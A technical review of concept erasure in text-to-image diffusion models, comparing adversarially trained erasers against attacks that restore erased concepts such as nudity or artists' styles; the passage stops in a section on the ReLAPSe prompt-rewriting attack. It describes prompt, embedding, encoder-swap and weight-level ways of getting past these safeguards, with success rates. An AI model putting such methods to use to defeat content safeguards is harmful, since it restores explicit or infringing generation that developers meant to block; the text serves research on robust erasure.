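# Does adversarially trained concept erasure in image generators hold against attacks it was not trained on?

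## What is concept erasure, and why was adversarial training added to it?

A text-to-image diffusion model generates pictures from written descriptions. It learns to do this from enormous collections of captioned internet images, which include pornography and the work of living artists, so the trained model can produce both on request. Concept erasure changes a trained generator so that it stops producing one chosen concept (an artist's style, an object, a person, nudity) but otherwise works as before. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) sorts the methods into three families: fine-tuning, which trains the weights further; closed-form edits, which compute new weights in a single calculation; and interventions, which steer the model while it runs without changing its weights.

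Demand for concept erasure arose because earlier safeguards fell short in Stable Diffusion, the openly released generator on which most of this research runs. Its first version came with a filter that blocked unsafe pictures after they were generated, but anyone with the code could switch the filter off. For version 2.0, the developers removed explicit images from the training data and trained again, which took about 150,000 GPU-hours. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this worked. On 4,703 test prompts, a nudity detector flagged 796 pictures from version 1.4 and still flagged 417 from version 2.0. The paper's own method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), reduced the count for version 1.4 to 134 with a thousand training steps and no new images.

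### How a latent diffusion model makes an image

The "latent" is a compressed form of the image. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained an autoencoder, whose encoder compresses a picture into a small grid of numbers and whose decoder rebuilds the picture from that grid. The compute-heavy work of generating an image then happens on the grid.

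To generate an image, a text encoder, in Stable Diffusion typically the text half of a model called CLIP, first splits the prompt into word pieces (tokens). It represents each token by a vector called its token embedding and uses these embeddings to compute a list of prompt vectors $c$. The sampler draws a latent of pure random noise. A second network, the denoiser, receives this latent together with $c$ and the step number $t$, and predicts the noise in the latent. The sampler removes part of the predicted noise and feeds the slightly cleaner latent back in. After several dozen rounds, often fifty, the latent is clean and the decoder turns it into an image in a single pass. The prompt influences the image through the denoiser's cross-attention layers, which weigh the prompt vectors separately for each location in the latent and mix the result into the computation.

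The denoiser learns to do this from real pictures. Training adds known noise $\epsilon$ to a picture's latent to get a noisy latent $z_t$, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the squared error $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\|^2$.

Left at that, images follow their prompts rather loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a way to strengthen the prompt's effect. During training they replaced the prompt at random with an empty one, written $\varnothing$, so that the same network also learned to denoise with no prompt at all. During generation the sampler asks for both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them. In the notation that the erasure papers use,

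$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)+\alpha\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)\big],\qquad \alpha>1.$$

With $\alpha=1$, the formula returns the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Gandikota and colleagues used $\alpha=7.5$ when they measured image quality. The bracketed term is the part that matters for erasure. It is the change the prompt makes to the prediction, which we can call the concept direction. If the two predictions were exact, moving along this direction would make the picture more recognisable as an instance of $c$, but Ho and Salimans caution that a real network's predictions do not guarantee this.

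### The ESD objective

ESD runs guidance backwards. Gandikota and colleagues start from a wish about probabilities: the erased model, with weights $\theta$, should produce a picture $x$ less often the more strongly the base model, with weights $\theta_0$, associates $x$ with the concept $c$. In symbols, $P_\theta(x)\propto P_{\theta_0}(x)/P_{\theta_0}(c\mid x)^{\eta}$, where $\eta$ sets the strength. Bayes' rule, together with the known link between noise predictions and gradients of log-probability, turns the wish into a training loss:

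$$\ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,c)=\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\Big(\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing,t)-\eta\big[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing,t)\big]\Big)\Big\|^2 .$$

When the prompt names the concept, the denoiser should predict what the base model would predict with no prompt, minus $\eta$ times the concept direction. A frozen copy of the base model supplies both terms of this target, so the procedure needs only the concept's name.

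A larger $\eta$ erases more of the concept but also does more damage to other images. At $\eta=1$ the method removed 83% of nudity cases and lowered a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%; at $\eta=10$ it removed 92% and lowered accuracy by 34%. The method has two variants, which change different weights. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, so it acts mainly when the prompt contains the concept's name, which suits erasing artists' styles. ESD-u changes the rest of the denoiser and has an effect whatever the prompt's wording, which suits erasing nudity.

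From the start, some concepts were harder to erase than others. On average across ten object classes, the share of pictures that a classifier recognised as the erased object fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, but for churches it fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%. In some cases the model had only stopped drawing the crosses. Gandikota and colleagues reported this as a limitation, but they also claimed in their abstract that users cannot circumvent the erasure even with access to the weights. Later researchers tested that claim rigorously.

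*Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) and *FlowErase-RL* (2026) still use ESD as a baseline. *FlowErase-RL* applies erasure to flow-matching models, a newer relative of diffusion models. Two prominent robust erasers, AdvUnlearn and Receler, are also built on ESD, as *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) notes.

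### Why plain erasure leaves openings

The ESD loss uses only one condition, the vectors for the concept's name. Many other vectors could lead the denoiser to the same picture, and the method relies on the erasure generalising to them. ESD does not change the text encoder or the decoder.

In *To Generate or Not?*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) built UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack on this gap that puts a few extra tokens in front of an ordinary prompt. It chooses the tokens using the denoiser's original training objective. Given a noisy version of a picture that shows the erased concept, it searches for tokens that let the erased model predict the noise accurately. If it succeeds, the picture is still a plausible output of the erased model for some prompt, so the ability to draw it has survived in the weights. The attack is white-box, meaning that it needs the model's weights and gradients.

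Under plain prompts, ESD reduces nudity detections from 796 to 134. However, the UnlearnDiffAtk attack succeeded against ESD on 73.24% of nudity prompts in tests by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), whose paper, *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, introduced AdvUnlearn.

That number is an attack success rate, the share of test prompts for which an attack makes the erased concept reappear. Both papers use image classifiers to check for the concept: NudeNet for nudity, a network fine-tuned on the WikiArt collection for painting styles, and a standard ImageNet classifier for objects. The rate can depend on how strictly a match is defined. When the 2023 team attacked an ESD model with Van Gogh's style erased, the style classifier ranked Van Gogh first for 32% of pictures and in its top three for 76%.

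The rate also counts prompts that needed no attack. In the UnlearnDiffAtk tests, which used 142 nudity prompts, Zhang and colleagues measured these separately:

| Input to the nudity-erased ESD model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, no attack | 20.42% |
| New random starting noise | 14.01% |
| Random extra text | 57.75% |
| Extra tokens chosen by UnlearnDiffAtk | 76.05% |

The gap between the last figure and 73.24% is four prompts, if the later test used the same 142. The random-noise figure averages over repeated draws for each prompt, so it understates how often an attacker would succeed by trying until one draw works. The random-text result is more telling because random text almost triples the rate without gradients or any knowledge of the model, so ESD had evidently learned to respond to familiar phrasings.

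Attack success rates are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would meet the concept by accident, because the test prompts are deliberately hard. In the AdvUnlearn tests, the rate for the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 100%. A generator that can no longer draw anything would also have a very low rate. When the AdvUnlearn team applied the ESD loss to the text encoder without adversarial training, the attack succeeded on only 3.52% of prompts, but the pictures were badly degraded. Their Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones (lower is better), was 59.10, compared with 16.70 for the base model.

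### Adversarial training as a two-level problem

Adversarial training came from image classification, where researchers had found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to a picture could fool a classifier. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) described the defence as two nested optimisations. Training alternates between the inner one, which searches for the change that most increases the current network's error, and the outer one, which adjusts the weights to reduce that error.

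For concept erasure, the AdvUnlearn paper of Zhang and colleagues writes the problem as

$$\min_\theta\ \ell_{\text{u}}(\theta,c^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c^*=\arg\min_{c'\in S}\ \ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,c'),$$

where $S$ is the set of inputs the search may use, here prompts that differ from the concept's own prompt $c_{\text{e}}$ by a limited amount. The attack loss is

$$\ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,c')=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c')-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c_{\text{e}})\big\|^2 .$$

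The attack loss is small when the erased model's prediction given $c'$ matches the base model's prediction given the concept's name. The inner attack minimizes this loss to find the input that best restores the concept. The outer step then applies the erasure loss $\ell_{\text{u}}$, such as the ESD loss, at that input instead of at the name alone. The next round repeats the search on the updated model.

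In classification, Danskin's theorem gives a reason to expect adversarial training to converge on something useful, because the gradient taken at the worst input is also a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The 2017 paper acknowledges that the theorem's conditions fail for real networks and that its search finds only approximate worst cases, so it relies on experiments in which the loss still goes down. The theoretical support is weaker for erasure, where the inner and outer losses are different functions and the theorem does not directly apply. A weak inner search also reduces protection. When the AdvUnlearn team cut the search from thirty steps to one, the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk against the finished model rose from 21.13% to 28.87%.

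Adding adversarial training to ESD in the most direct way reduced the success rate of prompt attacks from 73.24% to 43.48%, but worsened FID from 18.18 to 26.48. The full AdvUnlearn method, which also penalises drift on harmless prompts and trains the text encoder instead of the denoiser, achieved the 21.13% mentioned above with an FID of 19.34.

### Five places to attack

All of this protection applies to $c'$, the conditioning that comes from the prompt. An attacker could also intervene at other points in the image generation process described above.

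| Where the attacker acts | What the attacker changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | The words that go into the text encoder | Black-box: any user can type a prompt. A gradient search for effective ones needs the weights of this model or a similar one |
| Token embedding | The vectors at the text encoder's input, including vectors that match no word | White-box to learn the vector, then a copy of the model or a service that accepts custom embeddings |
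| Input image | The picture from which generation or editing starts | An interface that accepts pictures; the weights are not necessary |
| Latent or starting noise | The numbers on which the denoiser begins or continues | Control over the sampling process, in practice usually a local copy |
| Weights | The parameters of the erased model itself | The weight files and the means to train them |

The categories of access overlap, because an attacker can optimise a prompt on a model they have access to and then use it on another. Zhang and colleagues took UnlearnDiffAtk prompts found on ESD and tried them on a model erased with Forget-Me-Not. The prompts succeeded 81.69% of the time, though Forget-Me-Not is a weak eraser and a direct attack on it succeeded 97.89% of the time. The distinction nearly disappears for Stable Diffusion, because anyone can download the weights and attack at all five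 places. Gandikota and colleagues proposed erasure partly to make it safe to distribute weights.

Robust erasers run their inner attack at one or two of these places, usually the prompt or its embeddings. An unseen attack is one that differs from the inner attack in its search method, permitted range, input or access to the weights. The two-level problem does not guarantee protection against unseen attacks, because the minimum runs over $S$ and an input outside $S$ never enters the loss. Protection could still carry over if training against many restoring prompts damages the stored concept itself, but it could equally be limited to the inputs the inner attack searches. In AdvUnlearn's own tests, an attack with a learned token embedding succeeded on 39.44% of nudity prompts, nearly twice the rate of the prompt attack, which is an early sign that protection may not fully carry over.

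## Which attacks did the robust erasers see in training?

Researchers have filled the set $S$ in very different ways. All the inner attacks below search over vectors rather than actual words. The erasers Receler, RACE and RECE search among the prompt vectors that come out of the text encoder, while AdvUnlearn and the later STEREO search among the token embeddings that go in. A search on the output side can reach vectors that no prompt would produce, whereas anything found on the input side has at least passed through the encoder, as a typed prompt does.

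### RACE as a worked case

Kim, Min and Yang (2024), in *R.A.C.E*, took a model that ESD had already erased and trained it further. Their inner attack adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the prompt vectors $c$ of the concept's name. It looks for the $\delta$ that best lets the erased model denoise a picture of the concept:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le r}\ \big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(\tilde z_t,\,c+\delta,\,t)\big\|^2 .$$

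Here $\tilde z_t$ is the noisy latent of a picture that shows the concept, and $\epsilon$ is the noise in it. The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value among the entries of $\delta$, so each number in the prompt vectors may independently move up or down by at most $r$. Kim and colleagues set $r=0.1$.

The outer step trains the denoiser with the perturbed vectors in place of the name:

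$$\ell_{\text{RACE}}=\Big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c+\delta^*,t)-\Big(\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing,t)-\eta\big[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing,t)\big]\Big)\Big\|^2 .$$

This is the ESD loss, except that the first term includes the perturbation. The frozen base model still receives the plain name, so the whole box around the name gets the same target that ESD gave to the name alone. Using the perturbed vectors in the target as well produced worse pictures (FID 33.12 against 25.16).

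RACE's inner objective closely resembles that of UnlearnDiffAtk, but RACE works at a single denoising step, which reduces computation enough to repeat the search thousands of times. Kim and colleagues first checked that a perturbation found at one step could bring nudity back in an ESD model that had erased it. Each training iteration therefore draws one random step and searches for a perturbation only there. Training needs no stored pictures, because it produces the noisy latent by running the sampler from random noise to that step, with the concept's name as the prompt.

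RACE searches the box with projected gradient descent, the standard method from image classification. The search starts at a random point in the box and takes ten steps. Each step moves every entry by 0.025 and clips any entry that leaves the box back to its edge. The box is 0.2 wide, so ten steps can cross it from any starting point, and more would add little. The attacks RACE covers in training depend mainly on the box's size and position.

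In RACE's tuning experiments, the limit on perturbation size hardly mattered for nudity but mattered more for parachutes. With ten steps, the single-step attack restored nudity on 94%, 96% and 99% of prompts at limits of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and parachutes on 60%, 68% and 88%. Many perturbations that bring parachutes back therefore exceed the limit RACE uses in training. Kim and colleagues kept the smaller limit because they expected a stronger attack to damage other images.

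The box surrounds the concept's name, so it is well placed only if the name describes the pictures that the eraser should prevent. RACE lowered the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk by 33 percentage points for nudity but by only 11 for violence and 5 for illegal acts. Kim and colleagues suspected that the last two names were poor descriptions. They used CLIP's similarity score to measure how well each name matched the unsafe pictures that the base model generates from the test prompts. The scores were 0.658 for nudity, 0.533 for violence and 0.526 for illegal acts. Three concepts are too few to establish a relationship, but the explanation is plausible because "illegal act" names a legal category rather than a kind of picture.

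They also tried a variant that erases the word "nudity" and the three words closest to it in meaning. Attacks succeeded a little less often against this variant, but FID rose from 25.16 to 30.97.

### Receler and RECE: other searches on the encoded prompt

*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) is the oldest of these methods. Its inner attack keeps the prompt vectors of the concept's name and appends freely learned vectors to them, whereas RACE perturbs the existing vectors. Training adjusts the added vectors until the erased model's prediction matches the base model's prediction for the name, using the attack loss $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ from the AdvUnlearn formulation. The objective does not bound the size of the added vectors, so in principle the search has a much wider range than the RACE box, but in practice its range also depends on how long it runs.

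Training alternates between the inner attack and the erasure, keeping one fixed while updating the other. Small modules inserted after each cross-attention layer perform the erasure, and together they have 0.37% as many parameters as the denoiser. A second loss limits their effect to the parts of the image where the concept appears. The base model's weights do not change, so anyone who has the weight files can remove the modules and recover the base model, much as users could switch off Stable Diffusion's first safety filter.

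Training against the appended vectors, which are not words, also helped against prompts written in ordinary words. Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT write paraphrased prompts for ten kinds of object, many of which avoid naming the object. With the rest of the method in place, adding the inner attack cut the share of pictures that still showed the erased object from 26.3% to 17.6%. Protection can therefore carry over to inputs outside the training search, at least when nobody has optimised those inputs.

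Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, replaced the gradient search with a formula. Their method, RECE, builds on Unified Concept Editing (UCE), an earlier closed-form eraser that edits only the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers. The prompt vectors pass through these matrices when they enter the denoiser. UCE recomputes them so that the concept's name gives roughly the same output as a harmless text, for instance an empty prompt. RECE then looks for a vector $c'$ that, passed through the edited matrices, gives the output that the name $c$ used to give through the original ones:

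$$c'=\arg\min_{c'}\ \sum_i\big\|W_i^{\text{new}}c'-W_i^{\text{old}}c\big\|^2+\lambda\|c'\|^2 .$$

The sum runs over the key and value matrices $W_i$. This least-squares problem has exactly one solution, which RECE computes directly, without generating images, taking gradient steps or running the denoiser. It then erases $c'$ in the same way as the name. RECE does three rounds of this for unsafe content and one for an artist's style. The whole process takes about three seconds.

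The penalty $\lambda\|c'\|^2$ is the only limit on the search, and it is there to protect other images. When Gong and colleagues erased the solution found without the penalty, the model lost much of its ability to draw unrelated things. They proved that erasing a zero vector changes nothing, so the penalty limits the damage by pulling the solution towards zero. The penalised embedding still brought nudity back in the UCE model, but it matches the original output less closely than the unpenalised solution does. RECE therefore deliberately trains against an attack weaker than the worst case.

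RECE solves its inner problem exactly, but each round produces only one restoring vector per erased concept, for a total of three for nudity and one for a style. In the paper's notation, where a single vector represents the concept, erasing $c'$ adds a rank-one term to each matrix. The edit therefore changes the output only for vectors that have a component along one direction. If most restoring vectors share that component, a few edits will stop them, but the formula doesn't guarantee that they do.

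### AdvUnlearn and STEREO: searches at the encoder's input

AdvUnlearn moves both the attack and the training to the text encoder. For the inner attack, Zhang and colleagues placed one extra vector before the concept's name among the token embeddings. They started the vector at random and took 30 gradient steps of size 0.001 to reduce $\ell_{\text{atk}}$. They then updated the text encoder once, and ran this cycle 1,000 times. The method does not cap the vector itself, so only the number and size of the steps limit how far it moves.

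An iteration took 78.57 seconds on one workstation graphics card, or about 22 hours for the full run. Run times this long help explain why inner attacks are so much smaller than the attacks researchers use for testing.

The form of the inner attack mattered a great deal. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of using the learned vector against nudity prompts:

- placing it before the concept's name, after which UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 21.13% of test prompts;
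- replacing the name with it (36.63%);
- adding it to the name's embedding (45.07%).

They adopted the prefix. However, UnlearnDiffAtk also works by putting tokens in front of a prompt, so the training attack that did best has the same form as the test attack. The comparison therefore cannot show whether training on the prefix produces a stronger defence in general or only one that better matches this test.

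Training the encoder leaves the denoiser's base weights unchanged, so the erasure holds only while prompts pass through the retrained encoder. Zhang and colleagues presented this as a convenience, since the retrained encoder can be plugged into other generators derived from Stable Diffusion. But anyone with a local copy of the model can also plug the original encoder back in.

*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) argued that these earlier searches were not thorough enough and missed parts of the embedding space. Its inner attack is concept inversion, which learns a new token embedding from example pictures supplied by the base model, so that the erased model draws the concept again. The attack minimizes the same denoising error as RACE, but averages it over many pictures and all denoising steps, and does not bound the embedding's values.

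STEREO has two stages. The first alternates between erasing the concept from the denoiser and running concept inversion on the result. It saves each embedding the attack finds, and the next round of erasure also targets that embedding. After several rounds, the model resists the attack well but draws everything else poorly. The second stage therefore starts again from the base model and erases the concept once, steering away from its name and all the saved embeddings while using a set of harmless "anchor" concepts to preserve the model's other abilities.

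Srivatsan and colleagues also showed that erasing a list of words is not enough. A model trained to erase "church" and its synonyms stopped drawing churches for ordinary prompts, but concept inversion made it draw them again.

Of the five methods, STEREO has the least constrained search, but each round contributes only one embedding. The searches run on intermediate models, whereas the final model is derived from the base model by a different route and is never searched during training. STEREO therefore assumes that searching the intermediate models exposes the weaknesses the final model would otherwise have. Only an attack on the final model can test that assumption.

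### The inner attacks side by side

| Method | What the inner attack changes | Limit | Search | Part trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receler | Extra vectors appended to the encoded name of the concept | None in the objective | Learned vectors that match the base model's prediction, in alternation with erasure | Small modules added after the cross-attention layers |
| RACE | Every number in the encoded name | ±0.1 per number | Ten projected gradient steps at one random denoising step | Denoiser |
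| RECE | The encoded name, replaced by a new vector | A penalty on size | Closed-form least squares, one to three rounds | Key and value matrices in cross-attention |
| AdvUnlearn | One extra token embedding before the name | One token, no cap on its size | 30 gradient steps of 0.001 from a random start | Text encoder |
| STEREO | One new token embedding per round | None in the objective | Repeated concept inversion from pictures | Denoiser, restarted from the base model |

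All five inner attacks search over some form of the prompt, as the second column shows, and none searches over images, noise or weights.

### Four degrees of unseen attack

An "unseen" attack can differ from the inner attack by a little or a lot, so it helps to separate four degrees of difference, in order of distance from the training search.

1. A new search over the same inputs. The attacker stays within $S$ but uses a different loss, starting point or optimiser. Adversarial training aims directly at this case. If training had suppressed the true worst input in $S$, no other search over $S$ could succeed, so a success here means that the inner search missed something or that the outer step failed to suppress what it found.
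2. The same inputs with a wider permitted range. The attacker changes the same kind of vector but uses more tokens, a larger perturbation or no limit at all. Protection then has to extend beyond the region that the inner attack explored.
3. A different input. The attacker leaves the prompt alone, or uses it only as a supplement, and works through a picture, a latent or the starting noise. Training against prompt vectors helps only if it has also changed how the denoiser treats the concept once signs of it are already present in the latent.
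4. Changed weights. The attacker trains the erased model further or swaps parts of it. The model under attack is then no longer the one that the inner attack tested.

These degrees do not rank attacks by strength or convenience. Plugging in an old text encoder changes the model's weights and takes little effort, while a new search over the same inputs may take hours of computation.

The classification also depends on where the inner attack is applied. RACE searches the prompt vectors that the text encoder outputs, so an attack on the prompt text or token embeddings affects it only by changing those vectors. A rewritten prompt's vectors can be more than 0.1 away from those for the concept's name, so a prompt attack usually covers a wider range than RACE saw in training. AdvUnlearn's search has no such limit, so the same attack may be much closer to what it was trained on.

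Zhang and colleagues tested AdvUnlearn with UnlearnDiffAtk, which they called an unseen attack because its loss differs from that of the inner attack used in training. The inner attack is optimized to match the base model's prediction, while UnlearnDiffAtk is optimized to predict the noise added to a real picture of the concept. This makes it a new search, and it also searches harder, with 40 iterations at a learning rate of 0.01. Its range is wider in that it adds five tokens for nudity and three for styles and objects, where the inner attack adds one, but narrower in that its tokens must be real word pieces, while the inner attack's vector can be anything. Both attacks use the same input and put their tokens in the same place. Resistance to UnlearnDiffAtk is therefore evidence about the two nearest degrees, a new search and a wider range, but not about attacks through pictures, noise or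 weights.

The AdvUnlearn comparison of two white-box prompt attacks does not show how much the change of loss matters. Prompting4Debugging (P4D), which uses the same loss as the inner attack, succeeded on 19.72% of nudity prompts, against 21.13% for UnlearnDiffAtk. Zhang and colleagues interpret the lower figure as the expected result of training on that loss, but the difference is only two of 142 prompts. P4D was also slightly weaker than UnlearnDiffAtk against ESD and UCE, which had no adversarial training, so the gap is not evidence that training on the same loss helped.

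Concept inversion also resembles the inner attack used in AdvUnlearn's training. Both learn an unrestricted vector among the token embeddings, though they differ in the loss, the use of example pictures and the length of the search. Zhang and colleagues attributed concept inversion's higher success rate to the larger search space of continuous embeddings, but their own inner attack already searched that space. The higher rate must therefore come from how much of the space the inner attack explored, or from how well the outer step suppressed what it found.

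STEREO was trained against concept inversion. Its first stage used this attack to collect embeddings, and a test with it differs only by running the attack afresh on the final model. Srivatsan and colleagues used concept inversion to compare STEREO with RECE, RACE and AdvUnlearn, and found the other three vulnerable. This is a fair comparison of how well the models withstand concept inversion, but not of how far their protection extends beyond training, because only STEREO had trained on this attack.

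## Do robust erasers resist new prompt attacks?

New prompt attacks should be the easiest kind of new attack for robust erasers to resist, because these erasers train against vectors that need not match any word, while a typed prompt can use only real word pieces. Tests from 2024 mostly support this, at least for AdvUnlearn. However, two attacks from 2026 that rewrite the whole prompt succeed far more often.

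### What the attacks optimise and what they need

The two white-box attacks, UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D, use gradients through the erased denoiser. P4D also needs the unerased base model, because its loss compares the erased model with it. For Stable Diffusion, anyone can download the base model.

Given a picture of the concept, PEZ builds an entire prompt whose CLIP vector is as similar as possible to the picture's. It does not use the erased model. PH2P also fits a whole prompt to a picture, but with a different objective.

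Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion need only the text encoder. They search for strings of tokens that the encoder turns into vectors carrying the concept, even if the strings look odd to a reader. In *Erased but Exploitable*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) ran Ring-A-Bell with a population of 200 candidate prompts, each 16 tokens long, evolved over 3,000 generations. The success of such a search depends on how closely the attacker's copy of the encoder matches the one in the defended model. Receler and RACE leave the encoder unchanged, so an attacker can search the public CLIP encoder. AdvUnlearn retrains it, so an attacker who uses the public version is searching an encoder that the defended model no longer contains.

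The remaining route, transferring prompts from a surrogate model, can be classed as either white-box or black-box. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) counts ready-made sets of P4D, Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion prompts as black-box attacks, while other papers list P4D as white-box. Both usages are correct, but a ready-made prompt is a much weaker attack because it has never been fitted to the model under test.

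### AdvUnlearn's results in 2024

Zhang and colleagues ran three prompt attacks on AdvUnlearn for six concepts. The first column of numbers shows how often UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against ESD, which has no adversarial training.

| Erased concept | ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk | AdvUnlearn, UnlearnDiffAtk | AdvUnlearn, PEZ | AdvUnlearn, PH2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 73.24% | 21.13% | 3.52% | 5.63% |
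| Van Gogh's style | 36% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Church | 60% | 6% | 2% | 4% |
| Parachute | 58% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Tench (a fish) | 48% | 4% | 0% | 2% |
| Garbage truck | 26% | 8% | 4% | 6% |

The improvement over ESD is large for every concept, even allowing for the small samples. Each object had 50 test prompts, so one success changes the rate by two percentage points. The same model did worse under concept inversion, which searches over learned embeddings.

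The PEZ column deserves little weight because the attack is too weak to distinguish a robust eraser from a weak one. In the RACE tests, Kim and colleagues also ran PEZ against seven plain ESD models, and in all seven cases it succeeded less often than the unaltered test prompts did. For nudity, PEZ restored the concept on 8% of prompts, compared with 14% for the original wording.

AdvUnlearn's resistance also depends heavily on its penalty on drift, which is separate from the inner attack and covers 243 harmless prompts of the form "a photo of" some object. When Zhang and colleagues took the object names from the COCO image collection and had a language model remove any that might lead to nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 21.13% of prompts. Without the filter, the rate was 38.03%. With names from ImageNet, it was 45.07% with the filter and 51.41% without. Raising the penalty's weight from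 0.1 to 0.7 increased the attack's success rate from 13.18% to 36.63%, but the images matched their prompts better. The headline figure therefore reflects one balance between robustness and image quality, and a developer who cared more about quality would get a less robust model from the same inner attack.

Methods without adversarial training can also achieve low attack success rates. SalUn, which fine-tunes the weights most closely linked to the concept, had a lower rate than AdvUnlearn on nudity, 11.27%, but its FID was worse (33.62 against 19.34, where lower is better). ScissorHands matched AdvUnlearn's 6% on churches, but with an FID of 68.02. AdvUnlearn's advantage in these tests was that it resisted attacks with tolerable damage to other images.

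### Moving the encoder to another generator

Because AdvUnlearn changes only the text encoder, Zhang and colleagues could plug the encoder they had trained with Stable Diffusion v1.4 into other generators and attack those. They used UnlearnDiffAtk on nudity prompts each time:

| Generator | With its original encoder | With the AdvUnlearn encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 100% | 21.13% |
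| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 95.74% | 16.20% |
| Protogen | 83.10% | 42.96% |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 61.27% |

The protection transferred in full to version 1.5, a close relative of version 1.4. On Protogen and DreamShaper, community models that differ more, the encoder removed only about half and a third of the successes, respectively. Zhang and colleagues reasonably present this as evidence that the encoder remains useful as a plug-in. The result also suggests that the encoder learned to produce vectors that the v1.4 denoiser does not draw as nudity but other denoisers often still do. If retraining had removed nudity from the encoder's output, the other denoisers would have had nothing to work with. One would expect this result because the inner attack measured success only through the v1.4 denoiser.

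### RACE under the same attacks

RACE's record is weaker. Kim and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on seven concepts. Each cell gives the success rate against ESD, then against RACE.

| Erased concept | Original prompts | PEZ | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 4% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 26% → 0% | 36% → 4% |
| Golf ball | 4% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 16% → 10% | 16% → 6% |
| Church | 16% → 2% | 0% → 0% | 58% → 26% | 68% → 38% |
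| Parachute | 6% → 2% | 4% → 0% | 48% → 24% | 60% → 38% |
| Nudity | 14% → 5% | 8% → 2% | 75% → 49% | 80% → 47% |
| Violence | 27% → 11% | 13% → 8% | 84% → 75% | 79% → 68% |
| Illegal acts | 29% → 20% | 20% → 13% | 89% → 85% | 85% → 80% |

With RACE, white-box attacks rarely recovered Van Gogh's style, but they still produced nudity on about half the prompts. After RACE erased churches, ordinary prompts almost never produced one, but UnlearnDiffAtk recovered them on 38% of prompts, so testing with ordinary prompts alone would have missed this weakness.

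Kim and colleagues also tried to improve image quality by penalizing how far the weights move from the original model. FID improved slightly, from 25.16 to 24.42, but the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk on nudity rose from 47% to 62%, undoing almost half of RACE's improvement over ESD.

The RACE and AdvUnlearn papers both used UnlearnDiffAtk with 142 nudity prompts, but they reported different attack success rates for ESD, 80% and 73.24%, so their figures are only roughly comparable. That difference is too small to explain the gap between RACE at 47% and AdvUnlearn at 21.13%. The two methods also train different parts of the generator, so the gap does not show that AdvUnlearn has the better inner attack.

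### ReLAPSe: a language model learns to rewrite the prompt

UnlearnDiffAtk only adds tokens to the original prompt. Kolton, Marzol and colleagues (2026), in *ReLAPSe*, removed that restriction. Their attacker is a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which receives the original prompt and writes a new one from start to finish. Reinforcement learning then trains it to write prompts that work better. The reward for a prompt $y$, with prompt vectors $c_y$, is

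$$R(y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_{t_k},\varnothing,t_k)\big\|^2-\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_{t_k},c_y,t_k)\big\|^2\Big).$$

The first term is the erased model's error in denoising a picture of the concept without a prompt, and the second is its error with $y$. A positive reward means the prompt helped. The sum runs over $K=12$ randomly chosen denoising steps. The language model writes eight candidates for each original prompt, and training makes it more likely to write those that scored above the group's average.

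The attack uses almost the same signal as UnlearnDiffAtk. The attacker needs the erased model's noise predictions, which in practice requires a local copy of the model, but doesn't need to compute gradients through it.

Kolton and colleagues trained the attacker in two ways. One version specialises in a single target picture and trains for up to 1,000 steps, stopping as soon as a prompt brings the concept back. The other learns one shared policy for all the pictures and afterwards writes prompts without any further search. AdvUnlearn is the only robust eraser they attacked:

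| Concept erased by AdvUnlearn | UnlearnDiffAtk | ReLAPSe, one policy per picture | ReLAPSe, shared policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 21.10% | 93.66% | 84.51% |
| Van Gogh's style | 0% | 74% | 64% |
| Church | 8% | 92% | 100% |
| Parachute | 12% | 94% | 98% |

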